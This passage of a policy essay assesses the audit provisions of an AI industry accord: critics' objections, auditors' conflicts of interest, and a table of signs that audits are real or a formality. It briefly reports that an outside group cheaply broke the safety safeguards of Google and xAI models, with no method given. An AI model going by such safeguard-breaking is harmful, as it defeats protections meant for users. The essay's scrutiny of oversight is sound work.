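Barbry's main objection is that nobody will punish a company that breaks its word. He adds that an audit, the strongest tool in the document, will not stop incidents like the recent ones. That claim is too strong if an auditor finds a fault before it causes harm, but it is true of an audit that begins after a model is in use.

A second objection is that the Accord has no rules for auditors. Desai argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor, and that customers and regulators would not know how far to trust either.

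The accord also sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could hire one on 31 December 2026 and still be in compliance in 2030 without a completed report. This would be the easiest gap to close, because the task force has already agreed on other dates with the companies.

Some critics reject the whole approach. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race can reduce the risks. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them.

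Musk, who signed the Accord, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". This reasonably describes the regular meetings at which the companies will write shared standards, but not the third layer, which brings in an outsider.

Several of the people calling for stricter rules sell audits. Desai's article discloses that her firm, Schellman, provides the kind of assurance she writes about. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar argument. The article's summary states that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't." Duggan, a partner at EY, one of the largest accounting firms, advises directors on the Accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026). All three firms could gain from more demand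 for audits.

The objection can be right despite their interest, and the Gujarat trial, whose researchers had no audits to sell, supports it. Their interest matters more in judging the remedy. Desai wants minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. If the qualifications followed those for accounting and cybersecurity, they would suit established firms and might exclude a research group like METR, which knows much more about how models behave. But Desai says both kinds of expertise are necessary, so a fair rule would require an audit team to have both.

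### What to look for by spring 2027

An auditor hired at the deadline will have had four months by the end of April 2027. That is enough for a limited audit but probably not for a deeper one, so a missing final report would not yet mean that the Accord had failed. The lack of a named auditor or a stated audit scope would be much harder to excuse.

| What to look for | Sign that the Accord is working | Sign of a formality |
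|---|---|---|
| The auditor's name | The company names its auditor and discloses any other business between them | The company announces that it has an auditor but won't say who |
| Scope | The audit includes internal models and the security of the weights | The audit covers one public product, or only paperwork |
| Access | The auditor can test models with their safeguards off and interview staff alone | The auditor reads documents that managers selected |
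| Published findings | The auditor publishes its conclusions, including faults, and describes what the company removed | The public sees only a company press release |
| Changed releases | A company delays, restricts or repairs a model, and the auditor confirms why | No company can point to a decision that an audit changed |

A changed release would be the strongest evidence, because it would show that a company had made a real sacrifice. If no release has changed by April, that alone would prove little, since the models might have deserved to pass. Comparing the auditors' findings with those of outsiders would reveal more. FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards of Google and xAI in July. If the auditors at Google and SpaceX find nothing seriously wrong, and an outside group then breaks those companies' newest models just as cheaply, the audits will have missed something important.

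The Accord's effect will be hardest to see at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both had outside evaluators before the task force set its deadlines. They may simply name METR, although the December statement calls for an "auditor", not the "evaluator" that the Accord also allows. The effect should be easier to see at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, especially if one of them gives an auditor access that it had never given an outsider.
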